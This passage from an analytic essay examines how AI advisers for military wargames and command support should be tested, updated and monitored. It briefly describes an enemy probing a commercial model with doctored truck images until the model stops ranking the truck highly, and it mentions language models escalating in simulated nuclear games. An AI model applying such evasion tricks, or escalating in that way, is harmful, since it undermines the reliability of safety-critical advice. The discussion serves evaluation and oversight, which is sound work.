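Their security argument rests on these models being publicly available. Attackers can extract training data or copy much of a model's behaviour by sending it questions, without having its *weights*, the numbers set during training. An enemy may also have access to the commercial model that a military version is built on. On the island, the enemy could paint different words on a truck and show photographs of it to the commercial model until the model stopped ranking the truck highly. The trick might fail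 against the military version, but the enemy would have had unlimited attempts to find a good candidate.

Khlaaf and colleagues' other main concern is personal data. Commercial models learn from information about civilians, which could then help someone produce target lists. They cite the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender as examples of AI contributing to civilian deaths, but acknowledge that neither is a foundation model. The examples show that unreliable predictions about people can be deadly, but not how a vision-language model would perform. They also state that neural networks can't solve tasks outside their training data. That claim is now hard to defend as written, since current models handle many tasks that nobody trained them for, though they may still have trouble with rare military symbols.

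The strongest argument against using a separate model is that it might perform worse. In WARBENCH, the best commercial model complied with the law of war about three times as often as a small model that could run on a laptop. A force could protect its queries by running a large open model on its own computers, but the enemy could download the same model. Building a large model from scratch would prevent that but would be very expensive. None of these options would remove order effects, because the models would share the same basic design.

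Khlaaf and colleagues are most persuasive about what to test. They favour the older practice in safety-critical engineering of judging a system against a specific claim that evidence could refute. The claim that a model "supports commanders" is too vague for this, but evidence could refute the claim that, on a given type of map, officers using a given version of the model put the right site first more often than officers without it.

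### The case for moving quickly

The American case for adoption is clearest in the January 2026 AI strategy memo, where the Department of War (2026) tells its leaders that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department describes military AI as a race and doesn't estimate either risk. It wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and operators' feedback gathered "within days not years".

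The first of the argument's three premises is that delay is risky because a rival with a better adviser may gain an advantage. This is plausible, but it supports quick testing as much as quick fielding, and fielding a faulty adviser could also help the rival.

There is better evidence that unaided staff make mistakes. In DASH 3, people under pressure produced viable plans less than half the time. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* says decision support could in theory reduce human bias, but it also cites simulated nuclear games in which language models tended to escalate. Human error sets the level an adviser has to beat, but it isn't evidence that a particular adviser beats it.

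The last premise, that tools improve through use, is the strongest argument for putting advisers into games early. Players find faults that developers didn't think of, and a fault found in an exercise can be fixed before anyone depends on the tool. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* also argues that wargames are costly and opaque, and that wider access to AI tools would bring more varied ideas into foreign policy. Those ideas would be less varied, though, if everyone used the same model and accepted its first suggestion.

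People inside the armed forces also argue for use with limits. Under Major General Luke Cropsey's rule of keeping AI to narrow, familiar tasks, a model could rank damaged bridges for an engineer officer, but could not propose electronic warfare plans to someone who has never studied the subject. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) credits AI with better situational awareness and faster operations, but warns of fabricated outputs, misclassifications and opaque decisions, all of which are harder to handle under stress. Staff therefore have the least time to check a model's output in the fast-moving operations where using it is most attractive.

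### What the official rules ask for

The Department of War memo does more to speed up adoption than to define adequate evidence. It calls for eliminating "blockers" and names data sharing, permission to operate software, "test and evaluation and certification" and hiring in the same list. This could mean removing whatever holds up testing, or treating testing itself as an obstacle to deployment. The second reading fits the rest of the sentence, which mentions "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive requirements that aren't in statute, so a test rule that exists only as department policy offers less protection than one in statute.

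Some of the memo's measures could also reward the wrong behaviour. The memo requires metrics for how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and it bases future funding mainly on these metrics. An officer who accepts every ranking without checking it counts as a heavy user. Exercises that don't meaningfully include AI face a funding review, which gives organisers a reason to add an AI adviser even if they have no evidence that it helps.

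The memo requires benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, as a main criterion for buying models. It doesn't require testing whether a model gives the same answer when the list order, labels or map style changes. A ranking that depends on list order is hardly objective, so an invariance test would fit in these benchmarks.

According to INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate armed services committees' versions of the 2026 defence bill both called for AI governance frameworks and teams to manage, oversee and assess models. Meanwhile, the Pentagon's capacity to check for civilian harm has shrunk. Shoker and Dorsey report that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence fell from roughly 40 staff to nine during 2025.

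The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a pilot, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, that assesses language models in NATO's own games as rule adjudicators, player assistants, controllers of whole factions and scenario writers. The pilot is partly meant to set prerequisites for using AI in the centre's training and planning. Assessing these roles separately is sensible, because a model that writes good scenarios may still be a poor adviser.

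NATO's version of the Maven Smart System is much further along. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that the system reached full operational capability in August 2026 after extensive testing across Allied Command Operations, where headquarters had used it in exercises. However extensive the testing was, whether it would have caught an unstable priority ranking depends on what the testers changed and what they counted as a failure.

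Anyone applying a national or alliance rule, such as JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, should check whether it covers models that give different answers to the same question, whether it calls for both invariance and sensitivity tests, and whether approval lapses when the model changes. A rule that treats the model as ordinary software might require one correct output per input, which would leave the flip rate unmeasured.

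### Three levels of use

The table extends each position to three kinds of use. Some entries are inferences, because Matlin writes about wargames, while Shoker and Dorsey, and Khlaaf and colleagues, write mainly about targeting.

| Position | Classroom game | Game that informs plans | Live command support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matlin | Little, if the results stay in the classroom | An auditable safety case | A safety case based on more than wargames |
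| Shoker and Dorsey | Little legal proof | Tests of staff and tool together if the plans involve targets | Proof of lawful use before deployment |
| Khlaaf and colleagues | Care with personal and military data | A refutable claim and a model kept apart from commercial ones | The same, with the strictest application to targeting |
| Department of War | Start now | Start now and collect feedback | The latest model within 30 days, improved through field use |

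In a classroom, an instructor can stop the game and correct a bad ranking. War Room describes the US Army War College's AI-assisted seminars as a partial return to the free adjudication of early 19th-century Prussian wargames, and reports universally positive results. Those results are enough reason to continue the seminars, though they come from the college that ran the games, and students may enjoy a faster game without learning more from it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat worry that command intuition develops through practice, so officers who leave the synthesis to a machine may never acquire it. A college could check this by training half its seminars with an AI adviser and half without, then having everyone play a final game unaided.

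Mistakes in an analytic game can last longer, because they may become assumptions in a plan. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in November 2025 in which fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT 4.0, now long out of date, as Russia. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort, and the players had five turns, covering about 24 hours, to respond. The prompt assigned weights to Russia's priorities and institutions and included a penalty for escalation.

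The model produced coherent combinations of military, legal, economic and media pressure. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels, protested at the United Nations and stopped Arctic oil exports, and its response split the allied players. But it never made a direct nuclear threat, and the Russia experts thought it was too rational. Wolfe points out that the escalation penalty rewarded caution, so the model's restraint may simply reflect an assumption the designers built into the game. A planner might therefore be wrong to conclude from the game that Russia would keep the crisis below open war.

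The Arctic model also seems to have failed an informal sensitivity test. If NATO used force, the prompt raised the weight of Russia's defence ministry by 0.1, yet participants felt the pressure kept rising whatever NATO did. Wolfe suggests changing the weights by more and recording the alternatives the model rejected. That record would help, though the reasons a model states may not be what produced its choice. Before such a game informs a plan, its organisers should at least replay it many times with and without the penalty, and compare the model with people playing Russia. Wolfe's organisers designed their game to evaluate the AI adversary, which is close to the use Matlin recommends, and didn't use it for planning.

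Some critics doubt that AI players belong in analytic games. In a War on the Rocks essay, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue that games between models show how models behave, whereas wargaming is a method for studying how people think. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, adds that people bring grudges, preferences and forgetfulness to a game, which make it more like a real conflict. League and Dawson see more promise in AI players because, unlike human players, they can repeat a game often enough for experiments. The critics' objections are less damaging to the use of a model as an adviser, because an adviser doesn't need to reproduce human traits such as forgetfulness, and the evaluator wants to learn how the model itself behaves.

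Live command support needs the most evidence, and most of it can't come from games. *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation* (2026) uses a benchmark of 50 templated cases, with no real planners or intelligence, and acknowledges that the benchmark may reward plans experts would reject. Its requirements for any live evaluation include expert validation, human review, security controls and limits on autonomous action. An armed force could first run the model alongside a working staff without showing them its rankings, and have a panel review the recorded rankings later. This would expose the model to real reports and confusion without letting it influence decisions.

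### Why approval at one level doesn't carry upward

An unchanged adviser can become less accurate in a new setting. Suppose it is right on 95 percent of obvious cases and 60 percent of close calls. In a classroom game where 80 percent of cases are obvious, it is right 88 percent of the time. A busy headquarters may consult it only when the staff are unsure. If 80 percent of those cases are close calls, it is right 67 percent of the time.

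Live use also involves an enemy who can study the tool and deceive it. The consequences are real, messages no longer carry exercise markings, and exhausted officers may defer to the tool more readily. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a review of AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, warns against generalising from simulation results to operational safety. It recommends stating the domain, threat, time span and version that a test covered. Putting the same statement on the front of an adviser's test report would make it harder to present success in a seminar wargame as approval for use in war.

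Failing a lower-level test predicts how a model will do at higher levels much better than passing one does. A model that can't identify a convoy on a clean training map is unlikely to identify it on a cluttered operational one. Lower-level tests that take little effort are therefore a good way to reject models early.

### After a model update

The updated model may be better on average and still fail where the old one succeeded. Suppose the old version gets 246 of 300 scenarios right and the new one 255. Perhaps the new version fixed nine errors and introduced none. It could also have fixed 39 and introduced 30. If $c$ is the number of scenarios that went from wrong to right and $b$ the number that went from right to wrong, a standard test of the difference is

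$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

With nine fixes and no new errors, $z$ is 3, which is good evidence of improvement. With 39 fixes and 30 new errors, it is about 1.1, which could easily be chance. The second case is also worse for the staff, who have learned when to distrust the old version and now face 30 unfamiliar errors. Some of these changes will be random, so the evaluator should also run the old version twice and count the answers that differ.

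Retesting can fit within the Pentagon's 30-day target. In the worked evaluation, getting expert judgements took far longer than running the models, but the panel's rankings don't depend on the model, so they remain valid for the next one. Officers could then try the new version mainly on the 69 scenarios where the two versions differ, plus some planted errors, since a new model may be more persuasive when it is wrong. The evaluator should replace some scenarios each time in case earlier ones have reached a developer's training data.

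Chupilkin treats the model's identifier, the provider and the date as essential parts of a test result, because a commercial service can change while keeping the same name. He also recommends comparing obvious test settings with less obvious ones. When a model is used as an adviser, the record should also include the hidden instructions and the image-resizing software, and a change to either should trigger at least a short retest. Until the new version passes, the staff can keep using the old one for live work and try the new one in games, provided the contract guarantees that the old version remains available.

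### Monitoring in use

Headquarters rarely learn quickly whether a priority ranking was right. If the engineers go to the bridge and the road stays open, it might have stayed open without them. Monitoring should therefore include measures that don't require knowing the correct answer. The software could put every question to the model twice, with the entities in a different order, and record whether the top-ranked entity changed. If it normally changes for 10 percent of questions, 40 questions a day would produce about 20 changes in a five-day week, usually varying by roughly four either way. An update that doubled the rate would produce about 40, well outside that range.

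Testing the model every day on a small set of old scenarios with known rankings would reveal some changes that affect accuracy but not stability. The log should also record what the officer saw, chose and changed. If officers override the model less often over time, the model may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. Planting errors during training days could help to show which.

Routine monitoring will still miss rare disasters, so staff need a simple way to report near misses. Somebody outside the programme also needs the authority to withdraw the adviser while investigators find out what happened. The headquarters should practise working without it, because otherwise withdrawing it may look more dangerous than leaving a faulty system switched on.
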